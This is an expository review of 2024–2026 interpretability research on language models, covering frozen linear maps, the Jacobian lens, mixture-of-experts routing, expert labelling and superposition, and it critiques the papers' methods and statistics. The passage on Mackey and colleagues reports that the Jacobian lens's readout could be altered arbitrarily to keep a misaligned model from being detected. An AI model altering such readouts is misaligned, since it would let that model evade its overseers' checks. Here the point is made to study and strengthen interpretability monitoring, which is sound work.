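A recurrent network can reuse a handful of regions at every step. Brenner and colleagues introduced almost-linear recurrent networks in 2024 to model physical and biological systems from recorded time series. Each step computes

z_t = A z_{t−1} + W φ(z_{t−1}) + h,

where z is the state, and φ applies ReLU to only P of its entries and leaves the others unchanged. There are at most 2^P regions, so a network with two ReLUs has at most four, however large its state is.

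If each region gets a letter, the sequence of regions a network passes through can be written as a string. For the tent map, L can stand for values below 0.5 and R for the rest. Starting from 0.2, the first five values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives LLRLR. From the first three letters alone, we can tell that the starting value x lies between 0.125 and 0.25 and that the value three steps later is 2 − 8x.

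Brenner and colleagues' networks learned, from data alone, the simplest known piecewise linear forms of the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard examples of chaos. For these networks, a log of open gates comes close to the kind of explanation people hope gates will provide in general. The log shows which linear rule applied at each step, and there are few enough rules to study each one with the ordinary mathematics of linear systems. This works because a few linear rules happen to describe those systems well, and nobody has a comparable reason to expect the same of language.

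### Freezing a language model at one input

Most current language models have no linear regions to read, because of SwiGLU and other smooth functions. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtained a linear map anyway by freezing part of the computation at its values for one particular text. Besides SwiGLU's swish factor, this means freezing two other things:

- **The attention weights.** An attention block outputs weighted sums of vectors that are linear in the tokens' hidden states. Only the weights are nonlinear.
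- **The divisors in the normalization layers.** These layers divide each vector by a measure of its size.

The models' layers have no biases, so what remains is multiplication by matrices and addition. The final vector is

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k,

with one matrix J for each input token's vector x. Golden computed these matrices for several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

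The reconstruction had a relative error of about 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit. The later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit. The error shrinks with higher precision because the reconstruction is an algebraic identity, so the only error is from rounding. Arcadia Science, a biology research company, has used such maps on models of gene expression and of how genes affect traits.

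In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the ordinary derivatives by the input reproduces the output. At (2, 1) in the first example, the derivatives (−1, 3) give −2 + 3 = 1. This doesn't work in a language model, as normalization illustrates. Suppose a layer divides a vector by its length, turning (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the input to (6, 8) doesn't change the output, so the derivative in that direction is zero, and multiplying the derivatives by the input gives (0, 0). The frozen map multiplies by 0.2, which gives the correct output of (0.6, 0.8) for (3, 4), but gives (1.2, 1.6) for (6, 8), twice the real output.

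Golden acknowledges that the frozen map changes a lot even a short distance from the input, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always whole tokens. However, the usual way to test an explanation of a model's output on a text is to change a word, which moves the input to a point where the old map no longer holds.

### What the singular vectors add

The matrices are too big to read directly. In Llama 3.2 3B, each has 3,072 rows and columns, and there is one per input token, so a single prediction from an eight-token text involves about 75 million coefficients. Golden therefore used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part measures the input along one direction (its right singular vector), multiplies the result by a number (the singular value) and produces an output along another direction (its left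 singular vector).

For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The strongest left singular vectors decoded to possible next words such as "most" and "first". The right singular vectors decoded to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that had no clear connection to the text. The matrices were also close to rank one. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

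These results look striking until one compares them with a matrix that requires no knowledge of the model. For any nonzero x and any output f(x), the matrix

M = f(x)xᵀ/|x|²

turns x into f(x) exactly. At (2, 1) in the first example, it is (0.4, 0.2), and 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. The output is correct, but the coefficient of x₁ is positive, while the network's true coefficient is −1. Exact reproduction at one point is therefore no evidence that the coefficients mean anything.

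The same matrix would also pass most of the other tests. Its stable rank is exactly 1. Its left vector points along the model's output, so it decodes to the predicted word and the runners-up, and its right vector points along the input token's vector, so it decodes to that token. Anyone could therefore get a low rank and sensible top words without looking inside the model.

Golden's matrices contain more than this, since they come from the model's real weights and have further, weaker parts. A stable rank of 1.01 means that the second singular value is at most a tenth of the first. In Qwen 3 14B, some of these weaker parts decoded to words for coasts and for pieces of a bridge, such as "span" and "deck". The weaker parts are the most interesting of the results, because the trivial matrix has nothing like them. Showing that they matter would take an intervention, such as removing one part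 from the computation and correctly predicting how the model's answer changes.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* includes one kind of intervention. Golden computed a matrix from a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to a new text's vectors and mixed the result into that layer. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper calls its three examples pilot results. They show that the matrix encodes the concept, but a hidden state from the original phrase would encode it too. If a single component dominates the matrix, the intervention adds nearly the same direction regardless of the new text, much like the fixed steering vectors researchers already use.

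The frozen values also remain unexplained. They include every attention weight and gate, which determine what the model attends to and which units it uses. A word that affects the answer only by redirecting attention adds nothing to the sum J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k. Similarly, the LSTM rule that gives all the credit to the signal gives none to a word that affects the answer only through the gates.

### Directions that real inputs never take

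A newer technique, the Jacobian lens, uses ordinary derivatives without freezing anything. It measures how small changes to a hidden state in the middle of a language model affect the final layer, and averages the resulting matrices over many tokens. Researchers use the average to translate hidden states into words. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that if the individual matrices lie on a curved surface, their average can easily lie off it. Averaging can mislead even in the two-input network, whose coefficients are (−1, 3) at (2, 1) and (1, 1) at (1, 2). Their average, (0, 2), would mean x₁ has no effect, though it has one at both points.

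Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, found a problem that would remain even without averaging. Real hidden states occupy only part of their space, but a derivative also covers directions that lead out of that part. Suppose every real input to the two-input network had x₁ = x₂, with both positive. The output would always be 2x₁, and the maps −x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ + x₂ would both be correct. Adding 100(x₁ − x₂) to the network would change each coefficient by 100 but leave every real output the same, because the data determine only the sum of the coefficients.

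Mackey and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, someone could change the Jacobian lens's readout arbitrarily in this way, which could keep a misaligned model from being detected. As a remedy, they tried using only the directions that real hidden states take. The remaining contributions largely cancelled out in the middle and later layers, and they found that the lens's output depended substantially on the other directions.

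## What experts in language models respond to

In a language model with SwiGLU experts, the router makes the only discrete choices in a mixture layer. A log of those choices helps explain an output only if people know what makes the router choose each expert. Researchers have suggested that an expert responds to a subject such as law, to particular tokens such as "the", to a narrow task such as closing brackets, or to a collection of unrelated things. Several groups tested these ideas in 2026. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in which tokens they measured and how they scored the results.

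### Early reports

"Mixtral of Experts" (2024) tested whether experts specialize by subject. It measured what share of each expert's tokens came from each source in the Pile, a collection of text that includes research papers, legal documents and program code. The shares varied little, and routing seemed to follow syntax more than topic. "OpenMoE" (2024) reported that the token itself largely determined which experts processed it, whatever the context. But "OLMoE" and the "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" found that texts on different subjects activated noticeably different experts.

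Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that the first two results may reflect how the models were trained. Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of part of an ordinary network, which could have left them too alike to specialize, and OpenMoE may not have trained for long enough. In gpt-oss-20b, a newer model, they compared the experts used for "apple" in everyday text and in code. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers, where the hidden state depends more on context.

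*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar result for the word "bank". The experts chosen for it in "muddy river bank" and "the central bank" overlapped by 14%, 14% and 33% at three successive routing steps. Overlap is the number of shared experts divided by the total number of distinct experts in the two sets, so two sets of four with one expert in common have an overlap of 1/7, or 14%. The few shared experts seemed to handle function words. These are single examples, but they show that the token alone doesn't determine the route in these models.

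In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the tokens sent to that expert by its share of all tokens. Most of these ratios were close to or below 1, although a few experts had ratios well above 1 for program code or research papers. If each subject had its own experts, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be very high.

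An expert can have a high ratio for a subject and still process mostly other text. Suppose code makes up 5% of the text and an expert has a ratio of 4 for code. Then only 20% of its tokens are code. Comparing code with prose would show a clear difference in routing, but "code expert" would misdescribe most of what the expert processes. Lasy and colleagues make a similar objection to other evidence for subject experts. For example, researchers have removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code. The remaining experts must be useful for code, but they may do many other things too.

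*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* measured expert specialization with sparse autoencoder features and found that it did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing with model quality.

### The same few experts across subjects

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use different experts for different subjects. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine groups, such as mathematics, physics and the humanities. For each group, they averaged the router's weights at the last token of each question and listed the top k experts, where k is the number the model normally runs.

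| Model | Routed experts per layer | k | Mean overlap between subject groups | Gini coefficient of the weights | Gini if the same k experts always shared the weight equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Two random sets of eight experts out of 64 would share one on average, an overlap of about 0.07. An overlap of 0.87 means the subject groups shared nearly all their top experts.

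In each layer, Wang, Xu and colleagues identified a "standing committee" of one to five experts. To qualify, an expert had to be in the top k for at least eight of the nine groups, and its rank had to be both high and stable. These committees received up to 70.5% of the routing weight.

That concentration is less remarkable than it sounds, because the router keeps selecting the same experts but doesn't give them unusually large weights. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all experts get the same weight to nearly 1 when one expert gets all of it. If a layer always gave equal weight to the same k of its N experts, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, which is almost as high as the measured values. The 70.5% is the share of weight that goes to a committee of four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which runs six routed experts per token. If all six had equal weights, any four of them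 would receive 67%.

Even the repeated choices may depend on where the researchers measured. All MMLU questions have the same multiple-choice format, and the last token of each prompt probably serves much the same purpose, leading into the answer. The router may be responding to this shared position rather than ignoring the subject in general. Load balancing is another reason to doubt that the committees dominate everywhere. In one OLMoE layer, two experts received 30% of the weight, but if the load is balanced over ordinary text, two experts out of 64 should account for only about 3% of the choices on that text.

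Wang, Xu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. Small committees appeared again, but mostly with different members than on MMLU. Of the 14 layers they list, one had exactly the same committee, seven shared at least one member, and six shared none. By chance, only about one of the 14 layers would share a member, so some experts do recur across very different texts. But most of the membership changed with the kind of text, which is hard to reconcile with calling the committees "domain-invariant".

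The committees also changed with k. When the researchers lowered k from 8 to 6 in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained, and with k at 4, only 17% did.

Removing a committee from any one of the three layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite that Wang, Xu and colleagues highlight cut accuracy on MMLU from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and raised the share of questions without an answer from 3% to at least 36%. Of the questions that the model still answered, it got only 5–19% right, which is worse than guessing among four options. The removal therefore probably disrupted how the model answers, not just its stored knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with removing other, equally busy experts, so the test can't show that committee members matter more than other experts.

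Their case study is consistent with experts responding to format and syntax. Words such as "which" and "what", question marks, and function words such as "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same experts, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many.

### Routing follows the geometry of hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a simple reason why different texts can share experts. A router computes its scores by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix P, so similar hidden states must get similar scores. For two tokens with hidden states h₁ and h₂, they prove that

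|P(h₁ − h₂)| ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · |Π(h₁ − h₂)| + |P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)|.

Here Π keeps only the main directions, in which hidden states vary most, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in the main directions. The difference in scores is at most this factor times the difference between the hidden states in those directions, plus a remainder that is small when nearly all the variation lies in them.

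For example, suppose two tokens' hidden states differ by 0.1 in the main directions, the largest stretch is 3, and the remainder is zero. The difference between their score vectors then has length at most 0.3, so no expert can gain more than 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, on another. If the lowest-scoring chosen expert for the first token leads the highest-scoring expert not chosen by more than that, the second token must get the same experts. With a smaller lead, the choice can change even though the hidden states are almost the same.

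The inequality doesn't work in reverse, so similar router scores don't imply similar hidden states. If a router has 64 experts and the hidden state has 2,048 dimensions, at least 1,984 independent directions in the hidden state don't affect the scores. Two tokens can differ greatly in those directions and still get the same experts. In measurements on five models, tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call hidden-state similarity "necessary and sufficient" to explain similar routing, but their proof and plots support only "sufficient".

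This is a likely reason for the standing committees. Prompts with the same format may end in similar hidden states, and the router then has to route them similarly. But this doesn't show what an expert responds to, because that requires knowing what the hidden states represent.

A second result concerns load balancing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each hidden state as μ + ξ, where μ is shared by all tokens and ξ is specific to each token. They prove that if a router nearly minimizes a simplified balancing loss, μ must add about the same amount to every expert's score. For example, if μ adds 2 to expert A's score and nothing to B's or C's, A has an advantage for every token. If μ adds 0.7 to all three, only ξ affects the choice. The proof assumes the scores are small enough for the softmax to be nearly linear.

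In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the hidden states became more alike in deeper layers. The router's scores did not become more alike after layer 11, because the router was largely insensitive to the direction the hidden states shared. Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its experts without such a loss, showed no sign of this. But its hidden states didn't become more alike with depth either, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

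The theorem may explain why balancing over small batches weakens specialization. If a batch contains only Python, whatever marks a token as Python is part of μ, and the loss trains the router to ignore it.

### The same problem in different words

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether solutions to the same question use similar experts, as they should if experts respond to the question's content. They took solutions by many models to 30 questions from a mathematics competition and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the busiest experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. The lists for different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60%. This was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different questions, and well below the overlap between one model's repeated solutions to the same question.

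So the writer's style affected the experts about as much as the question did. But all the questions were competition mathematics, so even solutions to different questions had much in common. The 60% is also hard to judge without a baseline, because sets that cover 80% of the tokens can be large. If each set contained a random 60% of the experts, the overlap would be 43%.

Which experts the model used also depended on whether it was processing a prompt or generating text. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, the model used the same experts to process an exam question as it did for a passage about the history of Wimbledon. As it generated its answer to the exam question, its choice of experts shifted away from those it had used for the Wimbledon passage. In another test, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by how often the model used them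 on a single handwritten paragraph. This hardly affected how well the model predicted the text of prompts, but it made its predictions of generated answers much worse.

Removing the chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message, reduced this convergence in gpt-oss-20b, and another instruction-tuned model did not show a comparable effect. The convergence shows that an expert can look unnecessary on prompts and still matter for answers, though it is not a general property of mixtures. Measuring only the last token of a prompt, as in the MMLU study, misses everything that happens during generation.

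### Labels for single experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that most experts have roles a person can name. For each expert, they collected short passages in which it had its greatest effect, measured as the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A language model then read 20 of these passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words.

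To test the label, a second language model read 20 new passages. The expert had been highly active in ten of them, while the other ten came from other experts in the same layer. The model had to decide which passages fit the label. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of its "fits" answers that were right, with recall, the share of the expert's passages that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

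The researchers labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8. They conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than in subjects or single tokens. Four experts from OLMoE show what the scores can hide:

| Expert | Label, shortened | F1 | What the examples show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX mathematical environments | 1.0 | It processes many kinds of symbols in formulas and mostly promotes closing brackets |
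| Layer 9, expert 60 | Names from non-Western cultures | 0.88 | It responds to letter groups such as "iy" and "az", which are common in those names |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Mechanics of role-playing games | 0.82 | It runs mainly on words such as "and" and "of", and promotes game terms |
| Layer 11, expert 5 | Second half of common abbreviations | 0.46 | It completes "i.e.", but also "jungle", "Answers", file paths and web addresses |

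A label can score well and still give the wrong reason for an expert's behavior. The label for the names expert helps predict where the expert runs, but the expert seems to respond to spelling rather than culture. It also helps to look at an expert's outputs, because someone who read only a list of the role-playing expert's input tokens would see ordinary function words.

Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences based on the labels. Each had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the last "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They tested ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 sentences per expert, and ranked all the experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target word.

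In most cases, the labelled expert was among the top eight contributors. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this means that the router usually chose the labelled expert, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected by chance. The labels clearly predicted routing on new text. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but they calculated each expert's contribution without removing any experts, so the test can't show how the answer would have changed without them.

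The labels are often too similar to distinguish one expert from another. In one ERNIE layer, about a third of the 64 labels start with a phrase such as "sub-word segments" or "mid-word tokens", usually followed by a mix of technical terms and proper names. A person using these labels to guess which expert responds to a fragment of a chemical name would find many that fit.

### Many unrelated features in one expert

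Lasy and colleagues think that a single label usually can't describe what an expert responds to. A model needs to distinguish far more topics, constructions and formats than it has experts in a layer, so each expert must handle several. They compare two possible arrangements: domain specialization, where an expert handles related things, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, and superposed specialization, where it handles unrelated ones.

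There are two reasons to expect a single expert to respond to unrelated things. First, things that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, much as rarely active concepts can share a direction in a hidden state. Second, load balancing over small batches spreads each subject over many experts, which can leave each expert with a mix of subjects. Top-k routing allows this mixing because the inputs sent to one expert can come from several separate regions.

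To test the two accounts, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert served a single domain, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features were random, they would fall into an average of 16.6 clusters (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)). The actual averages were 10.8 for a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 for a late layer of gpt-oss-20b.

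Experts are not devoted to one narrow topic, but they are not random collections either. The averages lie about a third of the way from chance to a single cluster. The prediction of exactly one cluster is strict, because a medical expert could easily have features in several of the 50 clusters. Anatomy and medical procedures, for example, may not be in the same one. The test also counts every feature equally, even if one accounts for most of the expert's use.

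A single expert can respond to inputs with no obvious common subject. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister", to punctuation in code and citations, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes and resistors. Another responds to preprocessor directives in C and to herbs and spices.

However, an expert's inputs could differ in topic and still need the same processing. For example, the LaTeX expert would have features for many kinds of symbols, although its main effect is to close brackets. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by meaning or by the processing they need. Their cluster count is based on meaning, so it can't rule out experts that group inputs by processing.

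Routing also depended on many features at once. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a simple classifier given only each token's strongest feature predicted the chosen experts with an F1 of 0.28. With all 128 active features, it reached 0.79, compared with 0.37 for a lookup table based on the token alone. The F1 was only 0.44 in layer 16, where the autoencoder reconstructed the hidden state least accurately.

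### Why the scores for labels disagree

RouterInterp, the labelling method of Lasy and colleagues, shows a language model examples of up to 45 features for each expert. For every feature, it includes passages in which the expert ran and passages in which the feature was present but the expert didn't run. The language model then writes a description that can list several separate uses. They compared this method with Herbst and colleagues' method on a new test:

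| Method | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

One method's labels mostly scored above 0.8 in Herbst and colleagues' paper, but the same method scored below 0.4 in Lasy and colleagues' paper, partly because the tests contain different shares of positive examples. Herbst and colleagues used ten positive and ten negative examples, so always answering "active" gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative examples, which is close to how often an expert actually runs. On that test, always answering "active" still gives a recall of 1, but the precision falls to 0.15 and the F1 to 0.26.

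A useful label also loses points when the test has more negative examples. Suppose a scorer using the label recognizes 80% of the positive examples and wrongly accepts 20% of the negative ones. On the balanced test, this gives eight correct and two false detections, for an F1 of 0.8. On the other test, the same label gives 12 correct and 17 false detections, for an F1 of 0.55.

The positive examples also differed. Herbst and colleagues drew theirs from the 40 passages in which the expert had its greatest effect, the same pool that supplied the examples for writing the label. Those passages came from a sample of two million tokens, of which an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000. Lasy and colleagues' positive examples only had to contain a token that the router sent to the expert, so they include the expert's weaker and more ordinary uses. A label could therefore describe the strongest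 effects correctly and still fail their test. Lasy and colleagues also told their scorer to be conservative and reject matches based only on a shared word or broad topic. Under these conditions, 19% of the OLMoE labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method scored exactly zero.

RouterInterp also has the advantage that its descriptions can fill a paragraph, while the other method's labels have at most 12 words. A fairer comparison is with another version Lasy and colleagues tried, in which the language model could write as much as it needed but saw whole passages without the autoencoder features. This version scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so the features seem to help, but by less than the gap between 0.38 and 0.49 suggests.

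Neither method comes close to fully explaining routing. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp's average precision was about 0.47 and its recall 0.64, so its descriptions missed more than a third of the positive examples, and more than half of the examples they flagged were false positives. With the same error rates, RouterInterp would score roughly 0.7 on a balanced test, so the difference between 0.49 and 0.8 is weak evidence about which method is better.

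Lasy and colleagues checked the automatic scorer against people on 150 examples. It agreed with a person's judgment 86% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The scorer therefore seems to apply the descriptions much as a person would, but this check doesn't show that the descriptions would help anyone predict the model's answers.

### Paths through several layers

A sequence of experts might be unambiguous even if each expert in it is ambiguous. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, recorded each token's highest-scoring expert in successive layers and called the sequence its path. They plotted the paths of 500 colons through 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduced a list or statement, and colons in times of day followed visibly different paths.

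They then grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with the same path often had related meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also found paths for punctuation, people's names and verbs such as "said" and "explained". These paths appeared both in a model designed to have fewer paths and in one with ordinary routing.

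Ye and colleagues explain this by splitting each hidden state into two perpendicular parts. The visible part lies in the directions that the router's matrix responds to, and the blind part is the rest. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts, the visible part has at most 32 of the hidden state's 2,880 dimensions. The split is exact, so changing only the blind part can't change that layer's choice of experts.

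Across six models, a classifier given the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35%. A classifier given the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert about 65–75% of the time. Successive routers therefore use different information. For example, if one layer separated nouns from verbs and the next separated food from travel, the two choices together would narrow down a token's meaning more than either alone.

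The two parts also seem to contain different kinds of information. The language, the identity of the token and its position were mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. This comparison is uneven, because the blind part has thousands of dimensions and the visible part has only 32, so the blind part can hold more of almost anything. Comparing the visible part with a random part of the same size would show whether it holds less of this information than its size explains.

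Ye and colleagues got better evidence from a further test of gpt-oss-20b. They sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer, using the visible part of the hidden state, the blind part or the whole state. They grouped tokens that stayed in the same clusters from layer 8 to layer 16 and took ten samples from each group. On average, the ten samples contained 4.3 different tokens for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole state. Groups based on the blind part were therefore mostly copies of the same token, while groups based on the visible part contained different words with a shared function.

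This supports the idea that routers respond to something more abstract than the word itself, but it is weaker evidence that paths are easier to interpret than single experts, because Ye and colleagues didn't score single experts in the same way. An automatic scorer judged at least 95% of the groups interpretable for all three versions, including the groups made up almost entirely of one repeated token. Dividing tokens finely enough tends to produce coherent groups, whatever the division is based on.

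Paths divide tokens very finely. Nine layers of 32 experts allow 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, paths, even counting only the top expert of the four that gpt-oss-20b runs in each layer. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* measured a path entropy of 22.2 bits over about 7 million tokens in an ordinary model with 24 layers of 16 experts. That is equivalent to 4.8 million equally common paths, or about 1.5 tokens per path. A path that only one token takes is unambiguous but can't help anyone predict what happens to the next token. Cheng and colleagues raised the same problem about activation patterns in ReLU networks.

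Shorter paths are a possible compromise, since more tokens share them. Researchers could test this directly by giving readers descriptions of single experts, of coalitions and of short paths, all with the same total length, and comparing how well the readers predict routing on new text. Ye and colleagues also suggest changing only the visible part of a hidden state, which would redirect a token to other experts without altering the blind part. They leave open whether the model's behavior would change in an equally orderly way.

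## Whether sparser routing gives units that stand for one concept

An expert that responds to injuries, diodes and brand names could still be interpretable if it had a separate neuron for each. Some researchers expect this, especially in models whose routers pick a small share of the experts. Herbst and colleagues reported in 2026 that real language models show this pattern, but their comparison favors mixture-of-experts models in several ways.

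### Why routing might reduce superposition

In a dense model, which has no experts, the same neurons must represent every concept in the text. An expert processes only some of the tokens, so its neurons have fewer concepts to represent. It should therefore use less superposition, in which several concepts share a direction.

However, an expert also has fewer neurons than the whole layer. Suppose a layer has to represent 1,000 concepts, and a router divides them evenly among ten experts:

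| Layer | Neurons stored | Neurons that run per token | Concepts per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 100 neurons | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Ten experts of 10 neurons, one runs | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten experts of 100 neurons, one runs | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Dense, 1,000 neurons | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Sparse routing helps reduce competition among concepts for neurons because a model with ten experts can store ten times as many neurons for the same computation per token. Dividing the same neurons among experts would not reduce it. The router also has to sort tokens by concept, because if all ten experts receive commas, each may need its own neuron for commas.

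### A toy model with known features

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea on small networks with artificial data. Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Expert e computes

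h = W_e x,  x̂ = relu(W_eᵀh + b_e),

and the output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' reconstructions.

Each feature that an expert stores at full strength adds about 1 to ‖W_e‖², the sum of the squared entries of W_e. Dividing this sum by m, the expert's number of dimensions, gives the number of features per dimension. An expert that stores four features in two dimensions scores 2, and any score above 1 indicates superposition.

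The main comparison used 100 features and 20 dimensions in total:

| Experts | Dimensions per expert | Experts that run | Routing sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 25% |

The dense network had the most features per dimension, and that ratio fell as the number of experts rose. But the three mixtures had nearly the same routing sparsity, so comparing them can't show what sparser routing does.

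The mixtures also had less superposition partly because they stored fewer features. They stored about as many features as they had dimensions, while the dense network stored more. The dense network reconstructed the inputs better at every level of feature rarity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

The score itself may exaggerate the trend. For a mixture, it is

(1/k) Σ p_e ‖W_e‖²/m.

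Chaudhari and colleagues describe p_e both as the probability that expert e runs and as its average gate weight. The probabilities add up to k, but the weights add up to 1. If each of the 20 one-dimensional experts stores one feature and the router uses them equally, the score should be 1, but using weights instead of probabilities gives 0.2. If the researchers used weights, their scores are too low by a factor of two for ten experts and five for 20. The comparison between the dense network and the four-expert mixture isn't affected, since k is 1 in both.

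In a second experiment, with only two or three features, Chaudhari and colleagues did vary the routing sparsity. They kept one expert active at a time and raised the total from one to two or three. Superposition generally fell as they added experts. The dense networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition, while the mixtures changed more gradually. Each added expert also made the network larger, so sparser routing and extra capacity are both possible causes.

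"More monosemantic" in this paper means less superposition, not cleaner neurons, which can be polysemantic even without superposition.

### Probing single neurons in language models

Herbst and colleagues tested neurons directly in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense models. They used 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and code such as fractions and function calls, and simple properties such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without.

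They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether the concept is present. Each probe used between 1 and 64 neurons from one expert or one dense feed-forward block. They chose the neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. If a single neuron predicts the concept almost as well as 64 do, that neuron is probably largely dedicated to the concept.

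In the mixtures, one neuron was often enough to reach nearly the best possible F1 score, while the dense models needed more neurons. Almost every concept scored higher in the mixture than in a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all 7 billion. Among the mixtures, scores were highest in those with the sparsest routing and lowest in Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts per token.

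### Picking the best of many experts

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the score of the best layer in a dense model and of the best expert in a mixture. OLMo-7B has 32 layers to choose from, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts. The two models were matched on total parameters, but OLMoE still had about three times as many neurons to choose from (1,048,576 in its experts, against 352,256 in OLMo-7B's feed-forward blocks).

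With enough candidates, one of them will score well by luck. The paper describes a single split of the tokens, 75% for training and 25% for testing, and reports the test scores. If the researchers also used the test tokens to pick the best expert, that expert's score is too high. The bias is larger in a mixture because each expert receives only some of the tokens, which makes its score less precise.

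The table below is a rough calculation, not a result from the paper. It assumes that every candidate has a neuron that classifies 85% of tokens correctly, that chance affects each candidate independently, and that the router divides tokens evenly.

| Model | Routing sparsity | Candidates | Test tokens per candidate | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 | 87% |
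| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 | 312 | 90% |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3% | 6,144 | 78 | 98% |

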